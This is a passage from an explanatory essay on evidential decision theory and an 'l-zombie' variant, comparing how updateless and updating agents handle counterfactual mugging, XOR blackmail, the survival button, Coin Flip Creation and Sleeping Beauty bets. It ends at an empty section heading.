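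*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same trouble in a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements using a market where imaginary traders bet on them. A trader can bet that things will go badly if the agent takes a certain action. If this bet leads the agent to avoid the action, the bet is never tested, so the trader loses no money and can make the same bet in the next round.

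A common remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random to see what happens. Garrabrant pointed out that some actions, such as shutting oneself off, can't be undone, and that taking the $10 at random may have different results from taking it because it is better. He also thought that a truly random source, independent of the rest of the world, would make the agent follow CDT, because its random actions would be like outside interventions.

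Exploring at random would be disastrous for LZEDT, which affects the world only through correlation. If the l-zombie presses because of a private random number, its pressing is no evidence about what any physical agent does. The version in *Two Major Obstacles* uses pseudorandom numbers, which a program calculates, so exact copies would explore at the same times. But a merely similar agent might explore at other times. In One Button Per World, the l-zombie could then infer from its experiments that q is zero and pressing is safe, even if agent 2 would match every choice the l-zombie made deliberately.

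Another remedy is the chicken rule, which makes the agent do something else if it proves that it will take a certain action. A consistent agent can therefore never prove what it will do. Garrabrant said that, given enough time, such an agent will correctly prove that taking the $5 gives $5 and taking the $10 gives $10. But the rule was designed for a reasoner that draws every consequence of what it proves. One that searches less systematically might miss "I take the $5" and prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which is enough to complete the loop. *A simple approach to 5-and-10* has the agent consider every provable account of how its utility depends on its action, instead of stopping at the first. To be sure it has found them all, the agent would need something like a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop.

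One can also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and presents two logics that avoid Löb's theorem. Avoiding the theorem would block the fourth step of the argument, but the agent would still need a way to judge what would follow from an action it knows it won't take.

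Garrabrant gave a further example that is especially difficult for LZEDT. You have a twin with the same source code who faces the same choice, and you both get nothing if you choose differently. One reader had proposed an agent that always leaves itself a small chance of taking either note and disregards any proof about its own choice. Such an agent could still prove by Löb's theorem that its *twin* takes the $5, and therefore that it would get nothing by taking the $10. It could also prove that the two always choose alike, which favours the $10. If the agent takes the $5 when its proofs conflict, both twins take it, and what the agent proved about its twin is true. An agent that follows LZEDT has such a twin whenever its program is physically running, so it can't avoid the problem just by refusing to predict the l-zombie.

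### Building the bridge after all

Oesterheld soon returned to the idea that a process is you if it behaves like you. He published his proposal in October 2017, and his colleague Johannes Treutlein shared it in November as *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*. In his earlier post, Oesterheld had suggested requiring perfect correlation if implementation is all or nothing.

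With ordinary EDT, this simple rule makes your choice change abruptly. If agent 2 always does what you do, she counts as you, and pressing is worth −24.5. If she matches you 99% of the time, she isn't you, so you rule out world 2 and pressing is worth +1. Under LZEDT, the second case has a q of 0.98, and pressing is worth −24. It seems wrong that a 1% difference in her behaviour should change the value of pressing from −24.5 to +1, and LZEDT does better than the bridge here.

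Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism is a much more ambitious bridge. In Daniel Filan's 2022 interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that the laws of physics may be simple, but a rule that translates them into what a camera records is extremely complicated. An agent that frames its hypotheses in terms of its own camera also takes implausible ideas seriously. If somebody throws a towel over the camera, the agent may suspect that a constant of nature changes whenever every pixel goes black, because "all pixels black" is simple to describe in terms of the camera, though very complicated in terms of physics. Kosoy's agent instead describes the universe from outside and searches it for places where its source code is running. The agent should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there.

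Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the theory's test for whether a calculation is running. The agent considers possible answers to a calculation such as 7 × 9. If the physical history of the universe is compatible with only one answer, the calculation is running somewhere. If the history would fit 16 or 42 just as well as 63, nothing in the universe depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out or laid 63 objects out in a 7-by-9 grid.

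The rule also gives probabilities. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 0. The difference is 0.6, so under Kosoy and Appel's rule the program is running with probability at least 0.6. In One Button Per World, the corresponding difference is q. LZEDT uses q to measure how far agent 2's button depends on the agent's choice, while the physicalist rule would use it as a lower bound on the probability that the agent's program is running in world 2. A theory that builds the bridge therefore needs much the same information as one that avoids it.

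Kosoy and Appel didn't settle whether there is an objective fact about which calculations are running. Their rule works only for calculations whose results the agent's hypothesis leaves open. Kosoy remarked that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes. Whether a calculation counts as running therefore depends partly on what the agent doesn't know, as q does.

The original theory also restricted values in a strange way. It could establish that a calculation was running but never that it wasn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal the calculation. So it required agents to regard a universe that runs more calculations as at least as good as one that runs fewer. A selfish agent would have to consider death the worst possible outcome, and could never object to an extra copy of itself, however miserable. Kosoy admitted that she didn't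 know how to model people this way, since they can easily imagine fates worse than death. Ogren's version removes the requirement by counting no more calculations as running than the physical facts require.

*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) takes the division between agent and world as given, and finding that division is the hard part of the bridge problem. The paper models sensing and acting as bridges with hidden states of their own, so the action an agent intends can differ from the one its body performs. LZEDT can treat this difference as a weaker correlation. If agent 1's arm fails one time in ten, pressing gains 0.5 × 0.9 on average, and the threshold for q falls from 0.02 to 0.018.

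Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Actions become evidence about the environment, so the agent follows a kind of EDT. They proved that it can fail even in a very simple environment, where each observation repeats the last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the repetition will continue. No program could generate those sequences, and the agent might never choose them, so we don't know how the agent would behave in practice. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent learns any deterministic environment.

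Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, come closest to explaining the source of correlations between agents. Their agents also predict their own actions, using hypotheses about whole universes that include them. Agents may resemble each other because they share an origin, such as the same genes or base model, or because they found the same solution to a problem. A universe containing similar agents takes fewer digits to describe than one containing unrelated agents, because the description can reuse a program. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a prior favouring short descriptions therefore always makes an agent's behaviour informative about its environment. When two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma, each can take its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate.

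LZEDT could use such a prior to estimate q, but the estimate would depend on the prior's details. Suppose the agent knows only that agent 2 has a button. Suppose also that each extra binary digit in a description halves its probability, and that agents with unrelated programs don't affect q. If it takes five digits to say "she runs the same program as the l-zombie", q is about 1/32, or 0.031, and the agent shouldn't press. If it takes six, q is about 1/64, or 0.016, and the agent should press. The number of digits depends on the language in which the agent writes its hypotheses.

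## What follows from never updating on one's own existence?

An agent that follows LZEDT never rules out a world, even one in which nobody makes the agent's observation. In the umbrella example, this didn't affect the choice because the extra worlds added the same amount to every action. They matter when something in them depends on the agent's choice, for example when a predictor there has worked out what the agent would do.

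### Two kinds of updatelessness

Counterfactual mugging is such a case, because what Omega gives you on heads depends on whether you would pay it $100 on tails. If you follow EDT, you discard the heads world as soon as you hear "tails", so paying only loses you $100. Under LZEDT, the l-zombie hears "tails" in both worlds. If it pays, you pay in the tails world, and in the heads world Omega has predicted that you would. Paying therefore has the same expected value as before the toss, +$4,950, so you pay.

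An agent that follows EDT can reach the same result if it acts early enough. Suppose it hears on Monday that Omega will toss the coin on Tuesday. Both outcomes are still possible on Monday, so binding itself to pay is worth $4,950. Similar problems could arise at any time, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself immediately to follow whatever policy looks best by the probabilities it holds now. Oesterheld calls the resulting theory "son of EDT". Because EDT recommends this switch immediately, he thinks the complaint that EDT isn't updateless leaves little to argue about.

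Son of EDT is updateless only about what the agent learns after the rewriting. Its probabilities already reflect what the agent knew before then, including that it exists. LZEDT has no such cut-off and never updates on its own existence.

| Situation | EDT without rewriting | Son of EDT | LZEDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns after the rewriting that the coin fell tails | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
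| The agent already knew that the coin fell tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| One Button Per World, where the agent in world 2 isn't you | Press | Press | Don't press |

Oesterheld therefore said that LZEDT implements a particularly strong version of updatelessness, and he had doubts about it. He thought that not updating on one's existence is often counterintuitive, and that precommitment is the best justification even for ordinary updatelessness.

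### The survival button

Fallenstein gave up updating for a different reason, a puzzle in which your choice affects whether you exist to make it. The original version attached a gruesome penalty to one of the options. After a reader objected, Fallenstein agreed that losing a dollar would have made the point just as well, so this report uses a penalty of 1 unit of utility.

Omega put you into suspension in 2014 and wakes you in 2100. It hands you a box with a red button, and you lose 1 unit if you press it. Omega explains that it gave you the box because either humanity safely developed superhuman AI and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity wiped itself out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. In any other case, Omega would still have woken you, but without the box. Should you press the button?

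Suppose survival is worth 1,000 and extinction 0, each had a prior probability of 1/2, and Omega's predictions are wrong 1% of the time.

| Humanity | Omega's prediction | Do you get the box? | Probability if you would press | Probability if you would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survived | Press | Yes | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Survived | Refuse | No | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| Died out | Press | No | 0.495 | 0.005 |
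| Died out | Refuse | Yes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

The obvious way to update is to keep only the rows where you get the box. Fallenstein called this "naive Bayesian decision theory", and with a single observation it is the same as EDT. If you press, the remaining rows have probabilities 0.495 and 0.005, so the chance that humanity survived is 99%. Pressing is therefore worth 0.99 × 1,000 − 1 = 989. If you refuse, the chance that humanity survived is only 1%, and refusing is worth 10. So you press, giving up 1 unit and apparently saving the world.

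Under the prior, humanity has an even chance whether you would press or refuse. Someone who would press gets the box half the time and then loses 1 unit by pressing, so pressing is worth 500 − 0.5 = 499.5, while refusing is worth 500. An agent that follows LZEDT refuses, because its l-zombie has the box in all four rows and what the l-zombie does with it is no evidence about what happened to humanity.

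In the umbrella example, the value of an action under LZEDT was P(o) times its value under EDT, plus a constant C for the discarded worlds. The same formula applies here, with P(o) equal to 0.5 for both actions, but C now depends on the action. For someone who would press, the discarded rows contribute 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, so the total is 0.5 × 989 + 5 = 499.5. For someone who would refuse, they contribute 0.495 × 1,000 = 495, so the total is 0.5 × 10 + 495 = 500. Updating goes wrong because it discards nearly all the worlds in which humanity survives without your having to press anything.

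One reader still thought pressing the button was correct, at least for anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Another replied that you should ask what you would want to commit to before the story starts. Committing to one box leads Omega to put money in it, whereas committing to press only changes the circumstances in which Omega hands you the button.

### Caring less about worlds without you

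Fallenstein tried to rescue updating with what the essay called "pseudo-Bayesian decision theory". On this reading, you don't declare the worlds without you impossible. You keep them at their prior probabilities but stop caring what happens there. Let each world w specify humanity's fate and whether Omega's prediction is right, and let m(w, π) be 1 if policy π leads to your holding the box in world w, and 0 if it doesn't. The two rules are then:

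Naive: EU(π) = Σ P(w) · m(w, π) · U(w, π) ÷ Σ P(w) · m(w, π)

Pseudo-Bayesian: EU(π) = Σ P(w) · m(w, π) · U(w, π)

The second rule is the formula from *SUDT* with every outcome set to zero wherever you don't hold the box. When your choice doesn't affect whether you hold it, both rules choose the same action, because the sum in the denominator is the same for every policy. Unfortunately, this is also true in the survival button, where the sum is 0.5 whether you press or refuse. Under the second rule, pressing is worth 494.5 and refusing 5, half the naive values, so you still press.

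A second problem is that utilities normally have no natural zero, so adding the same amount to all of them shouldn't change what you decide. Suppose Omega creates you only if it predicts that you will press a button, and the world in which you press has a utility of 5. Under the pseudo-Bayesian rule, you compare 5 with 0 and press. If you subtract 10 from every utility, you compare −5 with 0 and refuse. Fallenstein could find no "utility of not existing" in ordinary Bayesian updating, and so didn't see how this rule could be what updating had meant all along. Fallenstein thought that someone should press if they were really indifferent to every world where they aren't holding the box, including one where they are the same until Omega fails to hand it over. But Fallenstein doubted that anyone is like that.

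Another possible repair is to rule out a world only if no policy would lead to your holding the box there. In each of the four combinations of humanity's fate and a right or wrong prediction, at least one of pressing and refusing would lead to your holding it, so this rule excludes none of them and gives the right answer. Fallenstein rejected it as ad hoc, since whether a world is ruled out could depend on which actions we happen to list.

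Wei Dai asked about a compromise in which you care less about worlds without you, but still care somewhat. He changed the prize in the counterfactual mugging from $10,000 to $101. A fully updateless agent still pays the $100, for an average gain of 50 cents. If you give the other world a weight of k relative to this one, you pay only if 101k is greater than 100, so k has to be above about 0.99. With the original prize, k only has to be above 0.01.

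A uniform discount handles the survival button badly. If k is the weight on worlds where you don't hold the box, pressing is worth 494.5 + 5k and refusing is worth 5 + 495k. You refuse only if k is above about 0.999, so you would still press if you cared 99% as much about those worlds. Dai's other suggestion, splitting your values into two parts, works better. The part that concerns others stays updateless, and the part that concerns yourself changes with what you observe. The fate of humanity belongs to the first part and is worth 500 whether or not you press. The cost of pressing belongs to the second, so you refuse. You would also refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging if you wanted the money for yourself, a conclusion Dai was prepared to take seriously. He thought that a fully updateless approach had trouble accounting for selfish values.

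### A letter about termites

A problem about a house has the same structure as the survival button but a less elaborate story. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call it XOR blackmail and analyse it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Soares and Fallenstein had described a forerunner, Evidential Blackmail. XOR is short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

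You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how you would react to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house is sound and you will pay, or the house has termites and you won't. You receive the letter. Do you pay?

Under EDT, you pay, because given the letter, paying means the house is sound and you lose $1,000, while refusing means it has termites and you lose $1,000,000. But paying doesn't prevent termites. Let p be the prior probability of termites. Someone who would refuse loses $1,000,000 × p on average. Someone who would pay loses that too, plus $1,000 whenever the house is sound, so refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − p) on average. If p is 1%, the average loss is $10,000 for someone who would refuse and $10,990 for someone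 who would pay.

Here the letter corresponds to Omega's box, the sound house corresponds to humanity's survival, and paying corresponds to pressing. An agent that follows LZEDT refuses to pay for the same reason as before. Its l-zombie has read the letter whether or not the house has termites, and the l-zombie's answer is not evidence about the house.

Yudkowsky and Soares favour functional decision theory (FDT), under which you choose as if you were setting the output of the mathematical function that your decision computes. They compare two homeowners who refuse to pay and do have termites. Fiona, who follows FDT, says that if she had paid, the predictor would have foreseen it and never sent the letter. Carl, who follows CDT, says that if he had paid, he would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. Carl is right to refuse, but his answer implies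 that a predictor who never errs would have erred.

A reader told Oesterheld that XOR blackmail is a much better objection to EDT than the usual ones. Oesterheld replied that it counts against ordinary EDT but not updateless EDT, since an EDT agent would commit to refusing if it had the chance before the letter came. He added that even an ordinary EDT agent might refuse if it could be a simulation. Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that whenever somebody predicts you by simulating you, you can't tell whether you are the simulation, and that this makes ordinary decision theories "more updateless".

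In the termite problem, a predictor that works by simulation has to simulate you reading the letter whether or not the house is infested, so someone reads it in every world. If you might be the simulated reader, and you update only by ruling out worlds, the letter rules out nothing and you refuse to pay. The simulated reader has the same role as the l-zombie, except that it exists. You still need a bridge to decide whether the simulation could be you, and the argument fails if the predictor uses some other method.

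Some defenders of EDT accept that one should pay. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, points out that once you hold a letter from a perfect predictor, it is logically impossible for you to refuse and have a sound house. That is true, but this kind of reasoning is why EDT looks like a way of managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the philosopher David Lewis that EDT recommends irrational news management. They deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, since FDT also recommends taking one box. EDT and FDT do disagree about XOR blackmail.

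### How far back can a commitment reach?

Neither the button nor the letter requires anything as strong as LZEDT. You were alive in 2014, and the homeowner was alive before the letter came, so either of you could have adopted son of EDT in time and refused. In Fallenstein's puzzle, "whether you exist" means only whether a version of you is holding the box.

In a variant of the story, Omega builds you in 2100 with the box already in your hands. You have no earlier self who could have committed to anything, and the first thing you know is that you are holding the box. Son of EDT presses because its starting probabilities already take this into account, while LZEDT refuses. Pressing looks no more sensible to me than it did before, but the two sides disagree about this kind of first-person evidence.

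In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni argues that a strong feeling that you should choose something is not a reason to choose it. Such a feeling can only help you find reasons, which then have to be convincing on their own. So we can't establish LZEDT by saying that you obviously shouldn't press, or refute it by saying that you should obviously ignore a world you aren't in.

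DiGiovanni's own reason for updating is that a world ruled out by your evidence "simply doesn't exist". EDT tells you to take the best available action, which may be to bind yourself to a policy. If you hear about the counterfactual mugging before the toss, you should commit to paying. If you are "born into" it, with the coin already down and no commitment made, you should keep your $100. On this view, these answers are consistent because you had different options at the two times.

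Dai replied in the comments that most agents would eventually make themselves updateless or descend from agents that had. He found it strange that, if updating is correct, almost nobody will be doing it. DiGiovanni didn't, since those agents had predecessors who bound them and he has none. Dai then imagined DiGiovanni resolving to become updateless one day and to use his current probabilities when he does. At that point, DiGiovanni could reason that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen had he known about the idea, and Dai asked why he shouldn't act as if he had. DiGiovanni answered that nothing he does now is a mistake from his present perspective, and that a hypothetical predecessor's perspective isn't his.

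There is no obvious reason to stop asking Dai's question at age fifteen, or at birth. Someone who accepts each step back ends up close to LZEDT, evaluating choices by probabilities that nobody ever held. But at the last step there is no younger self who would have made the resolution, so the argument from precommitment no longer applies.

A commitment can still cover some facts that you knew when you made it. In Fallenstein's version with the green sky, you have always known the colour of the sky, but one reader pointed out that you can know it is blue without knowing what that implies. Before you hear about Omega's game, Omega might as easily hand out prizes under a blue sky as ask for money under one. If you think the two equally likely, committing to pay under either colour is worth $4,950, as it is before an ordinary coin toss. Son of EDT can then pay too, as long as it treats Omega's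 explanation as something it learned after committing.

This doesn't work for existence itself. You know that the actual world contains you, however little you know about the games Omega might play. In One Button Per World, ignorance of the rules gives you no reason to sacrifice a unit for a world that you are certain isn't actual.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a more personal version of the argument. It suggests that readers make a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. They can then make updateless choices out of loyalty to their past selves, without believing that they can change the past.

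The essay tests this on a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The right one holds a glitter bomb, which would take hours to clean up, and the left one holds a real bomb. Omega, long dead, put the real bomb there only if it predicted that you would choose the right box on seeing a bomb in the left. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. Judged from before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking the right box makes hours of cleaning almost certain. The first policy is better unless burning to death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. So on this view you take the left box, even though you can see the bomb in it.

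An agent that follows LZEDT does the same, provided it would also take an empty left box. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on FDT, called this kind of recommendation "insane". Loyalty to a past self makes the choice easier to understand, and the essay describes someone who weeps over the decision and then goes through with it. But this argument requires a past self, so it also doesn't extend to the stronger kind of updatelessness.

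### Does a stable agent have to be updateless?

Another argument for updatelessness is that an agent without it will want to change itself. One reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness* argued that studying an AI's original decision theory is a waste of time if the AI would rewrite it as soon as it could.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, turned this into theorems about versions of Dai's theory. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends on what an agent does and not on how it comes to do it. For any policy on which an agent modifies itself, such as a robot changing its circuits with a soldering iron, there is another on which the robot only pretends to solder, then behaves as the modified robot would have. The two policies have the same utility under the fairness assumption, so an agent that compares whole policies by its prior never strictly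 prefers to modify itself.

The proof works for any prior, including one that already assumes the agent exists. It supports being updateless from some moment onwards but doesn't favour a moment before the agent existed, so son of EDT passes the test.

LZEDT may not pass this test, because it compares responses one at a time. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory, and chooses again after being told that this is the second try. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it thinks its other choice is green with probability r, and its present choice is no evidence about the other. Then green is worth 10r and red is worth 5(1 − r), so if r is below 1/3 it chooses red, and it may do so both times. Such an agent would willingly let somebody rewrite it to choose green.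 The second theorem, which covers agents that choose one response at a time, has to assume that such cases don't arise. Demski and colleagues admit that the agent's trust in itself therefore rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

### A prior that never changes

Martín Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), accepts that an agent should be updateless if it only wants the best result according to its prior, but he worries about how much then depends on that prior. In some situations an agent does better if it lets its actions depend on what it learns, while in others this dependence lets somebody exploit it. An updateless agent has only its prior to judge which situations to expect, and it can't use later evidence to correct that prior.

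Suppose a stranger asks you for $1,000. Your prior assigns a 1% probability to a world where a predictor pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would give this stranger money, and 99% to a world where the stranger just keeps your money. You then learn for certain that you are in the second world. Under LZEDT you still pay, because the expected value of paying under your prior is 0.01 × $1,000,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $9,010. This is counterfactual mugging if the 1% was a sensible estimate, but if the estimate was foolish, no observation will stop you from paying.

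Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents aren't afraid of information. For them, learning means responding to news as their past self would have wanted. Soto agreed and had never meant that they refuse to learn, but he replied that two updateless agents with different priors may still commit to policies that clash. If each is confident that the other will give way to a firm demand for 70% of some prize, both make the demand and neither gets anything. Soto knew of no convincing argument that even superintelligent agents would converge on priors that avoid this. He expects real agents to follow a policy for a long time but slowly revise it.

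The trade-off becomes sharper when Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as a digit of pi or whether some huge number is prime. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski says that we want an agent ignorant enough of the answer to pay Omega, but not so ignorant that it no longer understands the game. There seems to be no natural limit on how many rules of thumb about prime numbers the agent should be allowed to use. In the discussion, someone imagined Omega asking for a dollar because it would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4. The second prime is 3, and hardly anyone would want to be updateless enough to pay.

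LZEDT avoids this because it isn't updateless about mathematics, so an agent that has worked out the digit of pi refuses to pay. But it also gives up the benefits of being updateless. Demski distinguishes cases like counterfactual mugging, where being updateless benefits only a possible self you no longer believe in, from cases where it benefits you in your actual situation. His example of the second kind is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction for itself. An agent that does so and treats the answer as settled takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the black box empty. An agent that decides on one box without using the answer gets the million.

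Demski thought it unlikely that any natural theory would handle cases where the benefit is debatable without also handling cases where it is plain. LZEDT looks like an exception, because it pays in counterfactual mugging, which is a case of the first kind, but seems to fail to get the million in Agent Simulates Predictor, which is a case of the second.

### An agent made by a coin

In 2017 Johannes Treutlein devised a problem in which the agent's choice bears on which kind of agent exists. In the Coin Flip Creation problem, Omega offers you the two boxes from Newcomb's problem and tells you that it tossed a coin on the day it created you. If the coin landed heads, Omega made you an agent who would take one box and put $1,000,000 in the black box. If it landed tails, Omega made you an agent who would take both boxes and left the black box empty.

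Under EDT you take one box, since doing so proves that the coin fell heads. Under CDT and theories like FDT you take both, because the coin is not a decision that anyone could control or share. Treutlein thought EDT was right and the other theories were wrong.

One critic imagined three gurus who each raise two of Omega's children, one from heads and one from tails. The first guru teaches CDT, the second EDT and the third a theory like FDT. Whatever they teach, each guru ends up with one child who takes one box and gets the million and another who takes both and gets a thousand, so EDT deserves no credit for the rich child. Treutlein answered that Omega would have allowed for the gurus when it built the children, and that everyone's choices have causes they didn't pick. *No, EDT Did Not Get It Right All Along* makes the more basic objection that this isn't a decision problem, because the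 coin has already determined which decision procedure you run. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, you can sensibly ask which procedure you would want to run, because Omega's prediction depends on it.

The objection is a good reason not to use the problem to rank theories of advice. The problem is still useful for testing LZEDT, because it shows that the instruction to add "the agent" to every world leaves open which program the agent runs. Suppose the l-zombie runs one fixed program in both worlds, whatever Omega built there. Its action is then no evidence about the coin, and the physical agents do what Omega made them do. Either action is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500, so the agent is indifferent. Suppose instead that the l-zombie in each world runs the program Omega installed in that world. If it takes one box, the coin fell heads, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and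 two-boxing $1,000, as under EDT.

The second reading gives the answer Treutlein wanted, but to apply it the agent has to find the physical agent in each world and read off its program. That requires the bridge that the l-zombie was meant to replace. Oesterheld wrote only that it is unclear what LZEDT does in this problem and that EDT seems to get it right.

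## What happens when a world contains several copies of the agent?

LZEDT and ordinary EDT agreed about the umbrella partly because each world contained at most one agent making the observation. If a world contains several, an agent who updates on the observation has to decide how much their number matters. Oesterheld set this question aside when he described the bridge problem, but in *Naturalized induction* he claimed that LZEDT "doesn't need any additional anthropics". He expected it to behave like anthropic decision theory, or like EDT combined with the self-sampling assumption.

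### Knowing the world but not your place in it

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when you are, not about which world is actual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) repeats David Lewis's example of two gods who know every fact about their world, but neither knows which of the two he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts.

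*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes two rules for reasoning from such a position. Under the self-sampling assumption, you keep the ordinary probability of each world you could be in. You then treat yourself as a random pick from the observers in that world who belong to your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Under the self-indication assumption, you treat yourself as a random pick from all the observers you might be, across every possible world, so a world with twice as many observers in your position becomes twice as probable.

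The standard test case is Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings feel the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Self-sampling gives heads a probability of 1/2 if the reference class contains only Beauty's own awakenings, and self-indication gives 1/3. Halfers argue that Beauty knew she would wake up either way, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Thirders argue that over many repetitions of the experiment, only a third of the awakenings follow heads. In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) replies to the thirders with a game that pays 1 on heads and 2 on tails. Over many plays, a third of the winnings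 come from heads, but nobody would conclude that heads has a probability of 1/3.

### A bet at every awakening

Suppose that Beauty can pay x at each awakening for a coupon worth 1 if the coin fell tails, and that she wants as much money in total as possible. Under LZEDT, heads and tails keep their prior probability of 1/2. If the l-zombie buys the coupon, so does the physical Beauty whenever she wakes. She loses x once on heads and gains 1 − x twice on tails, so buying is worth

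0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x.

Beauty should buy at any price below 2/3. EDT with self-sampling gives the same sum, because her credence in tails is 1/2 and she takes buying now as evidence that she also buys at the other awakening.

EDT with self-indication raises the probability of tails to 2/3, so buying is worth

1/3 × (−x) + 2/3 × 2(1 − x) = (4 − 5x)/3.

Beauty now buys at any price below 0.8 because she counts the second awakening twice, once in the probability of tails and once in the payoff. At a price of 0.75 she expects to gain about 0.08, but her average result per run is 0.5 × (−0.75) + 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 = −0.125.

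Under CDT, Beauty considers only the coupon in front of her. The table gives the price below which she buys.

| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| CDT | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Zhang presents a bet from the philosopher Rachael Briggs in which the double counting guarantees a loss. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. At each awakening, a bookmaker offers her another that loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. With a credence of 1/3 in heads, an EDT agent values the second bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, so she takes it if offered a tiny bonus. She then loses 5 (less the bonuses) however the coin falls. Under LZEDT, the second bet is worth 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 10 = −5, so she refuses.

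A similar pair of bets traps halfers who follow CDT. Zhang concludes that EDT suits the problem better than CDT and that 1/2 is therefore correct. That doesn't follow, because thirders who follow CDT also avoid both traps. Armstrong instead thinks that if betting arguments can't decide between the two probabilities, probability may be the wrong tool for the problem.

### More weight without more probability

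The threshold of 2/3 in LZEDT comes from correlation alone. The l-zombie's choice is evidence about what every copy does, so a world with more copies contributes more to the sum. If Beauty woke 100 times on tails, she would buy at any price below 100/101 (about 0.99), although the probability of tails would still be 1/2. Oesterheld described this as giving "more weight to worlds that contain a lot of closely correlated agents".

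The weight can vary gradually. Suppose a drug makes Beauty erratic on Tuesdays, so the l-zombie's buying raises the probability that she buys on Tuesday by only q. The threshold is then (1 + q)/(2 + q), which rises from 1/2 at q = 0 to 2/3 at q = 1.

The dispute over what probability of tails Beauty should state becomes a question about how often the experimenters score her. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, her best answer is 2/3 if they score her at every awakening and 1/2 if they score her only once per run.

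The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a more extreme case against self-indication. Physicists have two equally good theories, one with a trillion observers in the universe and the other with a trillion trillion trillion. A "presumptuous philosopher" declares the second theory almost certain because it contains more observers, and offers to bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Under LZEDT, the second theory keeps its probability of 1/2. But if the larger universe contains a trillion trillion such philosophers who care about their combined winnings, they should still accept those odds, because they all win if the second theory is right. Armstrong thinks this is no stranger than other bets on small probabilities of enormous gains.

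### Whose money is it?

The threshold of 2/3 also depends on what Beauty wants. In the version of the problem Armstrong uses, a coin landing tails creates two identical people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, in identical rooms. Heads creates only one of them, with equal chances for each.

| What Sleeping Beauty cares about | Value of buying | Buys below |
|---|---|---|
| Total money | 1 − 1.5x | 2/3 |
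| Average money per person | 0.5 − x | 1/2 |
| Herself only, and on heads only if she is the one created | 0.5 − 0.75x | 2/3 |
| Herself only, but on heads whoever is created | 0.5 − x | 1/2 |

The last two rows represent two kinds of selfishness. In the third row, Sleeping Beauty identifies herself with one particular body, so she doesn't care if Snow White loses x in a world where only Snow White exists. In the fourth, she cares about whoever has her psychology when there is only one such person. LZEDT leaves the choice between these open, as it does in the button problem with selfish agents.

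The average depends on who else it includes. Suppose Beauty also cares about eight bystanders who exist whether the coin lands heads or tails. Buying then changes the average by −x/9 on heads and 2(1 − x)/10 on tails, so the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.64. It approaches 2/3 as the number of bystanders grows.

Self-sampling gives the same number. If Beauty's reference class includes the eight bystanders, her chance of being one of the people with a coupon is 1/9 on heads and 2/10 on tails, so her credence in tails becomes 0.64. Armstrong suggests identifying the reference class with the people an agent cares about.

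Oesterheld's comparison also depends on the reference class. With those eight bystanders in the class, an EDT agent that cares about total money buys at any price below about 0.78, and with a large crowd of them it buys at prices up to almost 0.8. Its choices match LZEDT's only if everyone in the class makes the same observation as the agent.

### Choosing to be linked

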